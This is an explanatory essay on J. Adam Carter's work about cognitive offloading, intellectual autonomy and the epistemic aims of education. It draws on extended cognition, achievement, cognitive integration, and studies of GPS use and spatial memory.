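# J. Adam Carter on cognitive offloading, intellectual autonomy and education

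## The question Carter asks about handing thinking to devices

J. Adam Carter is a professor of philosophy at the University of Glasgow who works on epistemology, the study of knowledge. In *Autonomy, Cognitive Offloading, and Education* (2018), he asks whether people who want their intellectual lives to go well should delegate as many "information-gobbling tasks" to their gadgets as they can. If they shouldn't, he asks how much delegation is too much and what sort of consideration could settle it. He approaches these questions through intellectual autonomy, roughly the governing of one's own thinking, and in particular the value of what he calls the "freedom to achieve". He then applies his conclusions to a debate in the philosophy of education about education's epistemic aims, meaning the intellectual goods, such as knowledge or understanding, that education should produce.

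*Educational Theory* published the paper in its December 2018 issue, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The University of Glasgow's *Professor J Adam Carter* page lists it under 2019, and gives his main interests as virtue epistemology (which explains knowledge through the thinker's own abilities and character), know-how, action theory, social epistemology and the epistemology of AI. The paper belongs to a symposium on "cheating" education, whose contributors ask whether people lose something of value when technology lets them skip the educational process. In *Cheating Education*, their introduction to the symposium, Tillson and Aldridge point out that schools already have a position on this, since schools often forbid students to bring notes or handheld devices into examinations.

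In *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement* (2017), a *Synthese* paper in which he refers readers to the education paper for related discussion, Carter's examples are smartphones, smart contact lenses, brain implants and drugs. He did not have chatbots in mind, but he has since considered them. He is co-investigator on a joint Oxford and Glasgow project that began in 2022, and the University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* page describes a 2025 online course in which the team uses ChatGPT to illustrate how people might outsource some of their thinking.

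### What counts as offloading

The term "cognitive offloading" comes from psychology. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), define it as physical action that changes how much information a task requires a person to process, "so as to reduce cognitive demand". Their examples are setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, so offloading needs no electronics and can take only a second. Carter is concerned with cases where a person uses something outside the head, such as a notebook or a phone, to do mental work that the brain would otherwise do.

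Cases of offloading differ in how much thinking the person hands over. Gilbert's stock example, from the Psychonomic Society interview *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, is writing down a shopping list instead of remembering it. The shopper has already decided what to buy, and the paper only stores the decision. A calculator does more because it carries out the operation itself, though the user still has to know which operation to choose and should notice an absurd result. Satellite navigation does even more, since it picks the route and corrects for the driver's mistakes, and a driver can arrive without ever having known where they were.

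People probably lose some skills when they hand thinking to devices. Neil Levy, the philosopher who leads the Oxford and Glasgow project, thinks people "probably really are" much worse at mental arithmetic than they used to be. In *Outsourcing Without Fear?* he blames the calculator, though he cites no measurements. For navigation, Carter relies on an article in *Nature* by Roger McKinlay, a former president of the Royal Institute of Navigation. McKinlay reports simulation tests in which drivers who relied on satellite navigation were more likely than those using paper maps to drive past the same place twice without noticing.

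Carter doesn't accept that people should keep using their mental skills to avoid losing them. In a later blog post, *Brainpower*, he points to skills that have declined without obviously leaving anyone worse off. Ancient Rome had memory workers who were paid to recite whole books of poetry, and printing made them unnecessary. From the late 1880s until about the 1970s, many office jobs required speed on the comptometer, a mechanical adding machine whose operator did part of the sum mentally. Hardly anyone has that skill now, and Carter sees no clear reason to revive it, since people can use their finite brainpower for something else.

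Levy makes a similar point using Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful because they would no longer practise remembering. The king may well have been right, but few readers would give up writing to get a better memory. So losing a skill is not enough to show that someone has offloaded too much, and we need a way to tell which losses matter.

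### Otto's notebook

There is also the prior question of whether using a tool always counts as handing work over to something else. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that it does not, because a tool that a person uses in the right way can be part of that person's thinking, not only an aid to it. Philosophers now call this view extended cognition.

Clark and Chalmers begin with small cases, such as the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can rotate a shape in their heads, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds. According to research that Clark and Chalmers cite, players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. If a brain implant did the same rotation, most people would call the process thinking. Clark and Chalmers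 see no good reason to call it something else when it happens on a screen. Their general rule is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it that without hesitation were it inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes new information in it and looks up old information when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks there too. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for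 her.

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. They reply that this adds an extra step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, and that nobody explains Inga's behavior by citing her beliefs about her own memory. They answer the worry that someone could steal the notebook, or that Otto can't read it in the dark, by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain and that she can't consult her memory while she is asleep. They also imagine a twin of Otto's, identical to him from the skin inward, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. If he and Otto believe different things about the museum, the difference lies in the notebooks.

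Not every tool qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case that make it a convincing one:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when the information in it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

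Clark and Chalmers consider it arguable whether past endorsement is required, since people might pick up beliefs subliminally, but they treat the other features as crucial. The further a case departs from Otto's, the less clearly the word "belief" applies. They thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Such people were much rarer in 1998 than they are now. Even today, a page that someone is seeing for the first time lacks the history of Otto's notes, which he wrote down himself.

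This view complicates Carter's question, because the word "outsourcing" implies a boundary between the person and whatever receives the work, and that boundary can move if the view is right. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, he delegates nothing when he looks up an address, just as Inga delegates nothing when she remembers one. An examiner who took the notebook away would be removing part of the ability being tested. Carter takes the view seriously, and writes in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation* that philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists have recently recognized ways in which our faculties, and even our beliefs, can be outside the skull. Anyone who accepts this can't judge whether offloading is excessive by how much of the work happens outside the head.

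Extended cognition doesn't remove the worry, however. Many philosophers reject it, and Carter himself cites critiques by Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa and by Robert Rupert. The case for counting a device as part of someone's mind also gets stronger the more automatically they endorse the information in it, as Otto does with his notebook. This is unlikely to reassure a teacher, since unthinking endorsement is a large part of what people fear from devices. Carter responds by looking for cognitive integration, which takes more than habit and easy access. The tool has to work as part of the person's own cognitive character.

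### Thinking for oneself without thinking alone

Carter is interested in handing thinking to devices because he cares about intellectual autonomy. He explains where the limits of that autonomy lie in his 2017 paper, and approaches autonomy through achievement in the education paper. The 2017 paper starts with three philosophers who praised independent thought, each for a different reason.

In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant condemned what he called immaturity, the inability to use one's intelligence without someone else's guidance. He thought people bring it on themselves when they lack courage rather than intelligence. The American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson went further. In *Self-Reliance* (1841), he admired the person who keeps the independence of solitude in a crowd, and he treated other people's opinions as a threat to individuality. Carter reads Kant as mainly celebrating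 self-determination and Emerson as mainly attacking servility, even in its weak forms.

David Hume made a narrower point about evidence. He thought that I need support from my own senses and memory before I can justifiably believe what someone tells me. For example, I might remember that this person has usually been right. This view privileges first-hand evidence over anything I learn from others. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, objected that people could not find such reasons for "the thousandth part" of what they hear.

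Carter then imagines a thinker who combines all of this in its most radical form. She never trusts anyone uncritically, never lets another person guide her reasoning, and takes active steps to keep other people's opinions from shaping her. Carter denies that this maximal independence makes her a good thinker. On most accounts, a character trait counts as an intellectual virtue because of its connection with goods such as true belief, knowledge and understanding. Her isolation cuts her off from those goods, so her independence is not a virtue. Carter compares her to someone so open-minded that they have no convictions left.

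None of the three philosophers held the whole of this view, and it is easy to argue against. But the argument does refute the idea that all outside help reduces a person's autonomy and that the ideal amount of help is none. Levy uses historical examples to make a stronger case against this idea. Members of Franklin's Arctic expedition starved in a region that the local Netsilik people considered rich in resources. In Australia, members of the Burke and Wills expedition died because they did not know how to prepare the nardoo plant as food. These people were capable and well equipped, but they lacked knowledge that others had built up over generations, and they could not have worked it out for themselves in time.

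Carter's alternative draws on the moderate account of autonomy in Robert Roberts and Jay Wood's *Intellectual Virtues* (2007). On their account, autonomous people rely on others to the right extent, with caution in some circumstances and trust in others. As Carter quotes them, autonomy cannot mean "that one never relies on the intellectual labor of another". Carter strengthens this claim and extends it to technology, arguing that an autonomous thinker *must* rely on other people and outsource cognitive tasks to gain knowledge, up to the point where she would lose the capacity for self-direction by doing so. Adapting a line of Kant's, he says that self-direction without a suitable base of knowledge is empty, and knowledge without the capacity for self-direction is blind.

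This limit concerns what a person is able to do, so they can let a device do a great deal of work today and stay within it, provided they could still take charge. It also rules out too little reliance as well as too much. Carter illustrates this neglected side in *Brainpower* with an imagined virus that makes human memories dissolve after a few days. People with well-kept digital diaries and practiced habits for using them cope, while those who had trusted their own memories can barely organize their lives. He concludes that we should ask both how much dependence is too much and how much unaided thinking is too much, and that the two questions may matter equally.

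The weak point in Carter's account is the notion of self-direction. He says in the 2017 paper that he is not committing to a detailed account of intellectual autonomy, and he thinks outsourcing goes too far only when it undermines self-direction in some "relevant, non-trivial way", which leaves most of the hard cases open. He comes closest to a definition in a footnote, where the person who has gone too far has an impressive stock of knowledge but can't judge, without outside help, what to look into next. A student who can no longer tell which questions are worth asking has gone too far by that standard, while a driver who is lost without satellite navigation has given up a skill but may still be able to direct their own inquiries.

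Levy tentatively suggests protecting general-purpose capacities, those that would be useful in most situations, and outsourcing the rest freely. He would happily let an implant translate Sanskrit, and he might let one do his calculus if he kept exercising his mathematical abilities on other problems. But he isn't sure that usefulness is all that matters. He argues that asking which capacities people need in order to flourish is different from asking which capacities it is important for beings like us to develop, and that someone might have reason to keep an ability they could get by perfectly well without. Carter's freedom to achieve bears on the second question.

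## Freedom to achieve and the aims of education

Only the abstract of Carter's 2018 paper is openly available, so this account of it rests on the abstract, on the summary in Tillson and Aldridge's introduction to the symposium, and on Carter's related work. The abstract and the summary together give the following argument:

1. Carter treats intellectual autonomy as one dimension of an intellectual life that goes well.
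2. Within autonomy, he concentrates on the value of the freedom to achieve. Tillson and Aldridge explain this as the freedom to achieve intellectual goods, as opposed to having them turn up whatever one's abilities.
3. He counts achievement among the valuable aspects of human life.
4. He warns that people who come to depend on machines may cut themselves off from opportunities to achieve.
5. He concludes that the gains from offloading "must be weighed against a restriction on autonomy".

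Neither the abstract nor the summary includes Carter's conclusion about education's epistemic aims. The definition of achievement below comes from a later paper he co-wrote, and the argument connecting freedom to achieve with a view about schools is a reconstruction.

### Solving an equation and copying the answer

Suppose two pupils have to solve 3x + 7 = 22. Maya takes 7 from both sides, divides by 3 and writes x = 5. Leo points his phone at the equation and copies the answer from an app. Both have the right answer, and if the app is reliable, Leo may even know that x = 5. But he lacks a cognitive achievement, which *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement* (Carter and Pritchard 2019) defines as an intellectual success that is primarily due to the thinker's own ability.

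The word "primarily" matters, because people can have an ability, use it and succeed for some other reason. In Carter and Pritchard's example, a skilled archer shoots at a target, and a dog snatches the arrow in mid-flight and drops it in the bullseye. The arrow ends up where the archer wanted it, but because of the dog rather than the archer's skill. If the dog jumps and narrowly misses the arrow, the shot is still an achievement, even though it nearly failed.

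Leo is more like someone who has just arrived in a city and asks a passer-by the way to a landmark, an example Carter and Pritchard take from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. The newcomer uses some ability, such as noticing whether the passer-by seems drunk, but most of the credit for the newcomer's knowledge of the way belongs to the passer-by. Leo's case would therefore be of little concern to a school that only wanted its pupils to know the right answers, but of more concern to one that wanted them to understand, since Carter and Pritchard treat understanding why something is so as a kind of cognitive achievement. An eight-year-old can learn from a fire officer that faulty wiring burned down the school and still have no idea how wiring could start a fire.

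Carter and Pritchard call an achievement strong if it takes a high level of skill or overcomes a significant obstacle, and weak otherwise. They value strong achievements more. Raising an arm is normally a weak achievement, but it becomes a strong one if somebody is holding the arm down. If the size of an obstacle depends on who is facing it, which seems right, then solving 3x + 7 = 22 is a strong achievement for a beginner and a weak one for her teacher. An app that solved the equation for them would then deprive the beginner of a much more valuable achievement than it would the teacher.

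### What freedom adds

If achievements are valuable, it isn't obvious why Carter needs to appeal to freedom. One plausible reason (a reconstruction) is that counting achievements gives the wrong result about people who could succeed but don't bother. Suppose Maya is tired one evening and does her homework with Leo's app. She achieves no more than he does, yet she could have solved the equations and he couldn't. She has the freedom to achieve but chose not to use it. This fits the limit on outsourcing in Carter's 2017 paper, which also concerns what people are able to do.

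Going by Tillson and Aldridge's summary, Carter thinks an app can limit Leo's freedom by making him dependent on it, even though it gives him an extra option and doesn't seem to take any away. Leo can always put the phone down, but if he relies on the app during the years when he would have learned algebra, he will be left with an equation he can't solve. Looking at an answer too soon can also take away his chance to discover it for himself, though he can still work through the steps afterwards.

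A device can also widen the freedom to achieve. With a calculator, a pupil who understands equations can try ones with awkward decimals that she might otherwise have given up on. The comptometer operators in Carter's blog post had a skill that nobody could have had before the machine existed. In the abstract of his 2017 paper, Carter suggests that even some extreme enhancements might be part of virtuous intellectual autonomy. So his 2018 conclusion shouldn't be read as counting equally against every device, because sometimes there will be a gain in autonomy to weigh against the loss.

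### Whether help cheapens an achievement

Some critics of enhancement would reply that successes of this kind aren't worth having because they come too easily. Carter and Pritchard discuss three such critics. Leon Kass fears that biotechnology could make achievements trivial by separating performance from effort. Michael Sandel says of athletes who use drugs that our admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". John Harris borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost* to defend what he calls the "freedom to fall".

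Carter and Pritchard compare the worry to playing a hard strategy game with a cheat code that removes every obstacle. The player wins, but it is hard to see why anyone would care. They also cite Gwen Bradford's example of reaching a mountain summit, which has no special value for someone who gets there by helicopter. In that case, at least, the climb seems worth doing because it is difficult.

Carter and Pritchard accept that difficulty matters, but deny that enhancement generally removes it. Their main example is Moddy, who takes modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that helps people stay awake. It lets her concentrate long enough to solve a mathematical problem she would normally have abandoned. Her success still owes a great deal to her mathematical ability, and an unskilled mathematician on the same drug would get almost nowhere. They add that people who find their usual puzzles easier are likely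 to move on to harder ones, so enhancement may lead to more impressive achievements.

Carter and Pritchard's last reply draws on extended cognition. The critics assume that only abilities inside the body count towards an achievement. But if a device can become part of someone's own cognitive system, a success that depends on the device can still belong to the person. Carter and Pritchard point out that the critics have to deny that this happens, which is controversial, but they don't try to prove that it does.

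The example of Moddy is convincing, but it doesn't help Leo's case. Her drug kept her awake while she did the mathematics, whereas his app did the mathematics and he copied the answers, which is much closer to using the cheat code. The difference is whether the aid supports the ability that the achievement depends on or replaces it. This also explains how Carter can warn about lost achievements in 2018 and defend enhanced ones a year later. The point about harder puzzles is weaker because it depends on what people do with the effort they save, and a pupil who finishes homework in five minutes may well stop there.

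### What should education produce?

Whether this matters to a school depends on what the school aims to produce. Tillson and Aldridge begin with a view they find in Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's work on enhancement, that education is one of several ways to improve faculties such as memory and critical thinking. Bostrom and Sandberg invite readers to compare the costs and benefits of years of extra schooling with those of a cheap, safe pill. Tillson and Aldridge object that the process of education may also have value. They argue that even if an injection had the same effects as watching *Romeo and Juliet*, nobody could justify skipping the play on educational grounds.

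In his contribution to the symposium, Aldridge argues that being a knower can't be separated from how a person came to know, so inserting a belief into someone's brain wouldn't give them knowledge. Carter doesn't need such a strong claim, because he can grant that Leo knows the answer and still say that something valuable is missing.

In 2011, the philosopher Michael Wheeler drew on extended cognition to suggest that schools should educate the "hybrid assemblages" that people form with their tools, and that there are "extremely good reasons" to allow more technology into examinations. Many teachers would resist this conclusion, but Wheeler still wants schools to train the brain so that it can contribute to the assemblage.

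Pritchard defended a similar view of exams in *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education* (2014), which distinguishes two ways a teacher can use technology as scaffolding. A child may use a whiteboard only until she can do sums in her head. But a teacher may also show a child the basics of arithmetic and then train her to use a calculator for harder sums, on the reasonable assumption that she will nearly always have one. Pritchard compares the teacher's guidance to the scaffolding around a new bridge. The guidance is removed at the end, but the connection between child and calculator remains. If the school wanted to build that connection, an exam with calculators may be the best way to test it.

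He also gives a practical reason why such aims change. Before 1971 a British pound was worth 20 shillings of 12 pence each, and shoppers had no pocket calculators, so schools had better reason to drill mental arithmetic than they do now.

Heersmink and Knight (2018), in *Distributed learning*, take up Wheeler's suggestion and ask what such exams would look like. An examiner might allow a tool as a temporary support, treat it as part of what the student knows, or take it away to see how the student copes. They think current exams focus too much on the unaided brain. Their model is Denmark, where high schools piloted exams with internet access and then extended them. Students could open most websites but couldn't communicate with one another. In Danish they might have to analyze speeches and film clips, and in mathematics they could look up formulas and check their results on calculation sites.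 Heersmink and Knight take these details from a 2011 article in *Times Higher Education*. The details illustrate what such an exam can be like, but they don't establish how well it worked.

Even with internet access, students in these exams had to know which formula to look for and how to judge what they found. Heersmink and Knight also deny that a student who looks up a procedure they failed to learn is extending their cognition in the relevant sense. So even under this defense of technology in exams, Leo would get no credit for the app's work, though a student who could use the app well as part of solving a larger problem would get credit.

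### Can a pupil offload good character?

Pritchard (2018) has a different view of what education is ultimately for. In *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, he argues that schools' main epistemic task is to develop intellectual character, made up of virtues such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness. He imagines information technology so closely joined to the brain that looking something up feels like remembering it. Schools would then have much less reason to teach facts, languages or arithmetic, but in his view their main epistemic task would remain.

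On his account, these virtues differ from skills because they involve a love of truth, which a lawyer can lack while arguing brilliantly for whichever side is paying. People can also have too much of the corresponding trait, as when someone conscientious obsesses over trivial details, whereas eyesight can't be too good. The virtues also guide how a person uses their skills and for what purpose. Pritchard gives the example of Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson looking at the same room. Watson sees an open window and a revolver on the mantelpiece, but Holmes sees what these facts mean because he is looking for the truth and knows which details matter. Technology could give Watson extraordinary eyesight, but Pritchard can't see how it could make him observant.

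This conclusion comes partly from how Pritchard describes the virtues. If they are by nature the traits that govern a person's use of tools, then a tool can't replace them. Heersmink and Knight are more cautious, and find it difficult "(but perhaps not impossible)" to think of technology as fully integrated into someone's character. They mention software that blocks distracting websites, which takes over some of the work of paying attention. A student who installs it shows some self-knowledge, but she also relies on the software for part of a virtue.

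Pritchard does not oppose technology in the classroom. He describes a project that taught critical thinking in prisons through group discussions and an offline version of an online philosophy course. He reports that over a couple of months the prisoners became better at explaining their reasoning and stuck with hard problems for longer. Since they had the course and the discussions together, the project can't show how much the technology contributed.

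In *Human Memory and the Limits of Technology in Education*, also part of the symposium, Puddifoot and O'Donnell address something more basic than character, which is how human memory handles information. Notes and web pages generally store information word for word, whereas human memory links new information to old, abstracts what different cases have in common, and revises itself. Neuroscientists think much of this happens as the brain replays recent memories during sleep, and that it takes at least a night and perhaps months. A student who reads something, saves it and forgets it may not keep it in memory long enough for this to happen.

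Puddifoot and O'Donnell argue that students then lose the ability to transfer what they learn. For example, a student who has learned in ecology that populations grow exponentially when nothing stops them may later see that diseases spread in the same way. A student who has only ever looked things up could search for how diseases spread, but would have no reason to search for anything about ecology. Puddifoot and O'Donnell base this argument on research into memory and don't compare pupils who learned with and without devices. They say they aren't calling for exams without technology, and they are happy for students to offload information that has no underlying pattern to learn, such as phone numbers.

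### A ban, free use or something between

Carter's argument gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the others. Suppose an app did Leo's algebra without harming his memory or his ability to transfer ideas. Puddifoot and O'Donnell would have no further objection, but Carter could still object if Leo never got the chance to solve anything himself. He is closer to Pritchard, since both care about what the pupil contributes, but good character is different from achievement, because a conscientious pupil can still fail at every equation. The two aims probably support each other in practice, because it is hard to see how a pupil could learn persistence without difficult problems.

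Carter's argument supports neither a general ban on devices nor free use of them. He asks for gains to be weighed against losses, and a ban would assume the result. A ban would also prevent achievements that need a device, such as the research that Danish students did in their exams. Free use fits his argument especially poorly for children, because an adult who hands over a skill to a device has usually learned it first, whereas a child may never learn it.

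The most natural reading, again a reconstruction, is that a teacher should decide what the pupil is supposed to achieve in a lesson and keep devices from doing that part. When the class is learning to solve equations, Leo should not use his app, though a calculator for the arithmetic does little harm. Two years later, in a physics lesson where the equation is a small step in a larger problem, the app may be fine, provided he could solve the equation without it.

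Teachers still have to decide which achievements are worth protecting, and they can't do so by difficulty alone. Long division with twelve-digit numbers is very difficult, but few people would want schools to spend a term on it. Every curriculum closes off some achievements to make room for others. Carter explains why closing off an achievement is a loss, but teachers need a further test to tell serious losses from trivial ones.

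## Which offloading undermines autonomy and which supports it

Carter comes closest to such a test in his *Synthese* paper (online 2017, print 2020), where he asks why some ways of depending on drugs and devices damage a person's intellectual autonomy while others don't.

Carter begins by comparing donepezil, which slows the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, with modafinil, which healthy people take to concentrate, as Moddy did for her mathematics. He expects readers to feel that the healthy modafinil user gives up some self-direction and that the Alzheimer's patient doesn't. The strength of the drugs can't explain this, because holding off dementia changes someone's mental life far more than better concentration does. Donepezil is a therapy, whereas modafinil is an enhancement, meaning that it takes a healthy person beyond normal functioning. Carter doesn't accept this as the explanation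 either, since it is unclear why exceeding the normal level should make anyone less autonomous. He looks for a better explanation in three cases where people do seem to lose their self-direction through enhancement.

### Neuromedia, menus and mood

In *The Internet of Us* (2016), the philosopher Michael Lynch imagines a society whose members have neuromedia, miniature smartphones wired into their brains that let them look anything up just by thinking. After several generations, an environmental disaster destroys the network, and losing it feels like going blind. Carter says these people suffer from learned helplessness, a psychological term for when people repeatedly find that they have no control over their surroundings and stop trying to gain any. He sees a mild version in drivers who use satellite navigation. They stop working out where they are, their sense of direction gets worse, and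 they need the device more. Someone who is helpless in this way can't direct their own thinking without the device, however hard they try.

Another case comes from Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google. Suppose someone visiting a new town asks the review site Yelp what to do and picks one of its five suggestions. She then starts typing a question about it into Google and accepts an autocomplete suggestion. She ends up with new beliefs and the impression that she followed her own interests, but other people decided which options she saw. In a footnote, Carter answers the objection that every library shelf frames people's choices too. He says that people who offload more expose themselves to more framing, and that designers build framing into technology for their own purposes, which can include manipulation.

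The remaining case is about drugs that change how people feel. Some epistemologists think that emotions such as curiosity help guide good inquiry, so it matters whether curiosity caused by a pill is really the person's own. Felicitas Kraemer argues that it can be, because an emotion is authentic if the person experiences it as theirs, whatever caused it. This fits reports from patients who say they first felt like themselves on Prozac. Carter doubts that people can judge this reliably. He cites experiments by George Newman and colleagues, who found that people tend to believe the true self is good. People will therefore be quick to identify with feelings they approve of, and mood-enhancing drugs tend to produce such feelings. This is his weakest case, because the experiments were about moral judgments, and a pleasant or useful feeling isn't necessarily morally good.

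### What integration requires

Carter thinks that in all three cases people's own agency is disconnected from the way they form and keep their beliefs. He traces this to a lack of cognitive integration, which he explains with a character invented by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Mr. Truetemp has a thermometer in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know it is there. His beliefs are reliable, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows the temperature or to credit him for being right, because the thermometer isn't part of his cognitive character.

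Carter draws on Clark and on Pritchard for three conditions that a device or drug has to meet:

- Access: the person can use it much as they use their own faculties. A phone that someone only occasionally carries doesn't qualify, and neither does a drug that they take irregularly.
- Automatic endorsement: the person trusts it by default, as people normally trust their eyes.
- Ownership: the person appreciates that it is reliable, and has accepted it in an "epistemically respectable way".

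The access and automatic endorsement conditions are familiar from Otto's notebook. The ownership condition separates integration from mere habit. Carter imagines scientists who secretly fit a blind man with a device that turns visual information into touch. The man might come to use it constantly and trust it completely, but he would be no better off than Mr. Truetemp, because he never had any grounds for relying on it.

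Lynch's neuromedia users have constant access to their implants, trust them and, unlike Mr. Truetemp, know they have them. But they have let every other way of finding things out atrophy, so they can only check whether neuromedia is reliable by using neuromedia. Carter compares this to proving that the laws in a book are valid by reading in the same book that they are. He concludes that the users have lost their self-direction because they fail the ownership condition.

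Carter then supposes that the users keep up other methods of inquiry and occasionally check their implants against the world, so that they would notice a fault. He thinks they can now take ownership of what they learn from the implants, and he sees no clear threat to their autonomy. They have the same technology as before and may consult it just as often, so enhancement can't have been the problem.

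The same change fixes the other cases. The Yelp user can learn how menus influence her choices and how to get around them when she wants something else. Carter cites a study in which such training reduced framing effects in medical decisions. Someone taking modafinil for the first time doesn't know how it affects their thinking, but a careful user can build up a track record. Patients taking donepezil need to do less because the drug mostly prevents changes to the mind rather than introducing new ones. Therapeutic drugs aren't always safe, though. Xanax can help anxious people concentrate, but it can also cause memory loss, which people who have it often deny. Carter thinks how we depend on something matters more than what it is or why we depend on it.

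We can apply this test by asking whether a person could notice, by some independent means, that the device had gone wrong. But two of the conditions are in tension, since automatic endorsement requires trust without scrutiny and ownership requires vigilance. They are probably compatible if the person trusts the device from moment to moment and checks it occasionally, as most of us do with our eyesight. Carter doesn't say how much checking is enough, and a user who checks very little will look much like one who never checks.

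### Use it or lose it

If people need independent ways of checking their devices, they must keep some of their unaided skills. But Carter argues in *Brainpower* that losing such skills isn't in itself a loss of autonomy. If the skills of his Roman memory workers and comptometer operators could disappear without harm, "use it or lose it" can't explain what is wrong with Lynch's society.

The memory virus in Carter's BRAINDRAIN case reverses the neuromedia case, because the people who trusted their own brains are now the helpless ones. Carter's point is that being bad at using tools is also a way of being helpless. He wants a less "bioprejudiced" account of autonomy, one that counts the ability to offload well among the abilities a person needs to protect. He doesn't conclude that everyone should move their memories onto devices, since a power failure would then leave them in the same position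 as Lynch's society.

His historical examples favor his case, because nobody needed a memory worker's skill to tell whether a printed book was accurate. But in arithmetic, someone who has lost all feel for numbers can't see when a calculator's answer is absurd, for example after they press the wrong key. The essay doesn't mention integration, but combining the essay with the *Synthese* paper gives a plausible rule that people can lose a skill if they keep enough ability to check whatever replaced it. Checking usually takes much less ability than doing the whole job unaided.

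### Do taxi drivers' brains shrink?

Carter cites a study of London taxi drivers to support the claim that unused abilities decline. He says it found that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory, shrank in drivers who relied entirely on GPS, compared with those who relied mainly on mental and paper maps. The published research on London taxi drivers doesn't show this.

*Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (Woollett and Maguire, 2011) is the main study that followed the same people over time. It scanned 79 trainee taxi drivers before they learned London's roughly 25,000 streets, and rescanned those who returned three to four years later. The 39 who had qualified and returned now had more grey matter in the back part of the hippocampus. The 20 who returned without qualifying showed no change, and neither did 31 men who had never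 trained. The study therefore found no shrinkage, and it didn't compare drivers who used GPS with drivers who didn't. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* summarises other studies that compared taxi drivers with bus drivers and doctors, but it lists no comparison with taxi drivers who depended on GPS.

Carter may have merged this research with an experiment described in Popular Science's *Navigating with GPS is making our brains lazy*. When people found their own way, their brain activity rose and fell with the complexity of the streets, but this relationship disappeared when they followed directions. The experiment measured brain activity during a journey, not brain size years later.

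The evidence about GPS and memory is better, though fairly thin. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments and found that those with more lifetime GPS use had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. They retested only 13 people three years later, and again more GPS use went with worse memory. *How is GPS used?* lists several other studies that link dependence on GPS to a poorer sense of direction or more anxiety about finding the way. Most of this evidence is correlational. GPS may weaken people's navigation, but people who get lost easily also have more reason to use it.

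Carter's mistake does little harm to his argument, because he cites the taxi drivers in support of a view he goes on to resist. Some of the actual findings even help him. Woollett and Maguire report that the newly qualified drivers were worse than the untrained men at recalling a complicated figure after half an hour, so memorising London may make people worse at other things. This fits his remark that brainpower is finite. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that, among older drivers who were poor at finding their way, those who used GPS drove more, with a typical mileage of about 6,400 against 5,000 for those who didn't. This is also a correlation, but we would expect it if refusing to offload can leave people less able to run their own lives.

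### Learning to persevere

A person might check their devices carefully and lose only skills they can spare, and still become worse at thinking. Turner (2022) argues this in *Neuromedia, cognitive offloading, and intellectual perseverance*. People acquire intellectual virtues by repeatedly doing things such as questioning, inferring and imagining. Offloading reduces how much of this they do, and too much offloading can make them mentally passive. Offloading can therefore prevent them from developing or maintaining these virtues.

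Turner applies this to perseverance, the disposition to keep going when an intellectual goal is hard to reach. Offloading becomes more excessive as someone uses a device more often and for more kinds of task, with no sharp cut-off. An ordinary calculator poses little risk because it does one kind of job and most people use it only occasionally. Neuromedia could remember, plan, calculate and decide for its users all day. They would rarely have to struggle with anything, so it could undermine their perseverance even if it never failed or gave a wrong answer.

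One objection Turner considers comes from Carter's 2018 education paper. Devices may take over the work of gathering information, but somebody still has to manage the devices. Turner quotes the paper's claim that "we cannot have cognitive offloading 'all the way down'". Carter's point holds for notebooks, which are useless unless their owner writes in them, keeps them up to date and remembers to look. Turner grants this but replies that managing a device is often trivial compared with the work it saves, and that people will increasingly offload the management as well. The second reply is stronger, because a person who lets a device decide when to use other devices has given up some of the work that was supposed to remain theirs.

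Another objection is that neuromedia might become part of the user's mind, in which case using it would no longer count as offloading. Turner answers that a device could be part of someone's thinking without being part of their intellectual character. This distinction also takes the argument beyond Carter's integration test. The careful neuromedia users own what they learn, because they know their implants are reliable, but they may still give up on the first hard problem that the implants can't solve.

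How worried we should be depends on what people do with the effort they save. Turner accepts that once a device has relieved responsible users of menial work, they might persevere at goals they care about more. A historian who no longer copies out references by hand can spend longer on a difficult source. So the argument establishes only that heavy users will lose some occasions for practicing perseverance, not that they will lose the trait itself. Whether they find other occasions is an empirical question that nobody can yet study in people with neuromedia.

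### Spare networks or spare skills

In *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, Levy suggests protecting general-purpose capacities, and perseverance looks like a good example of one. Turner's concession about responsible users is close to the condition Levy puts on his calculus implant.

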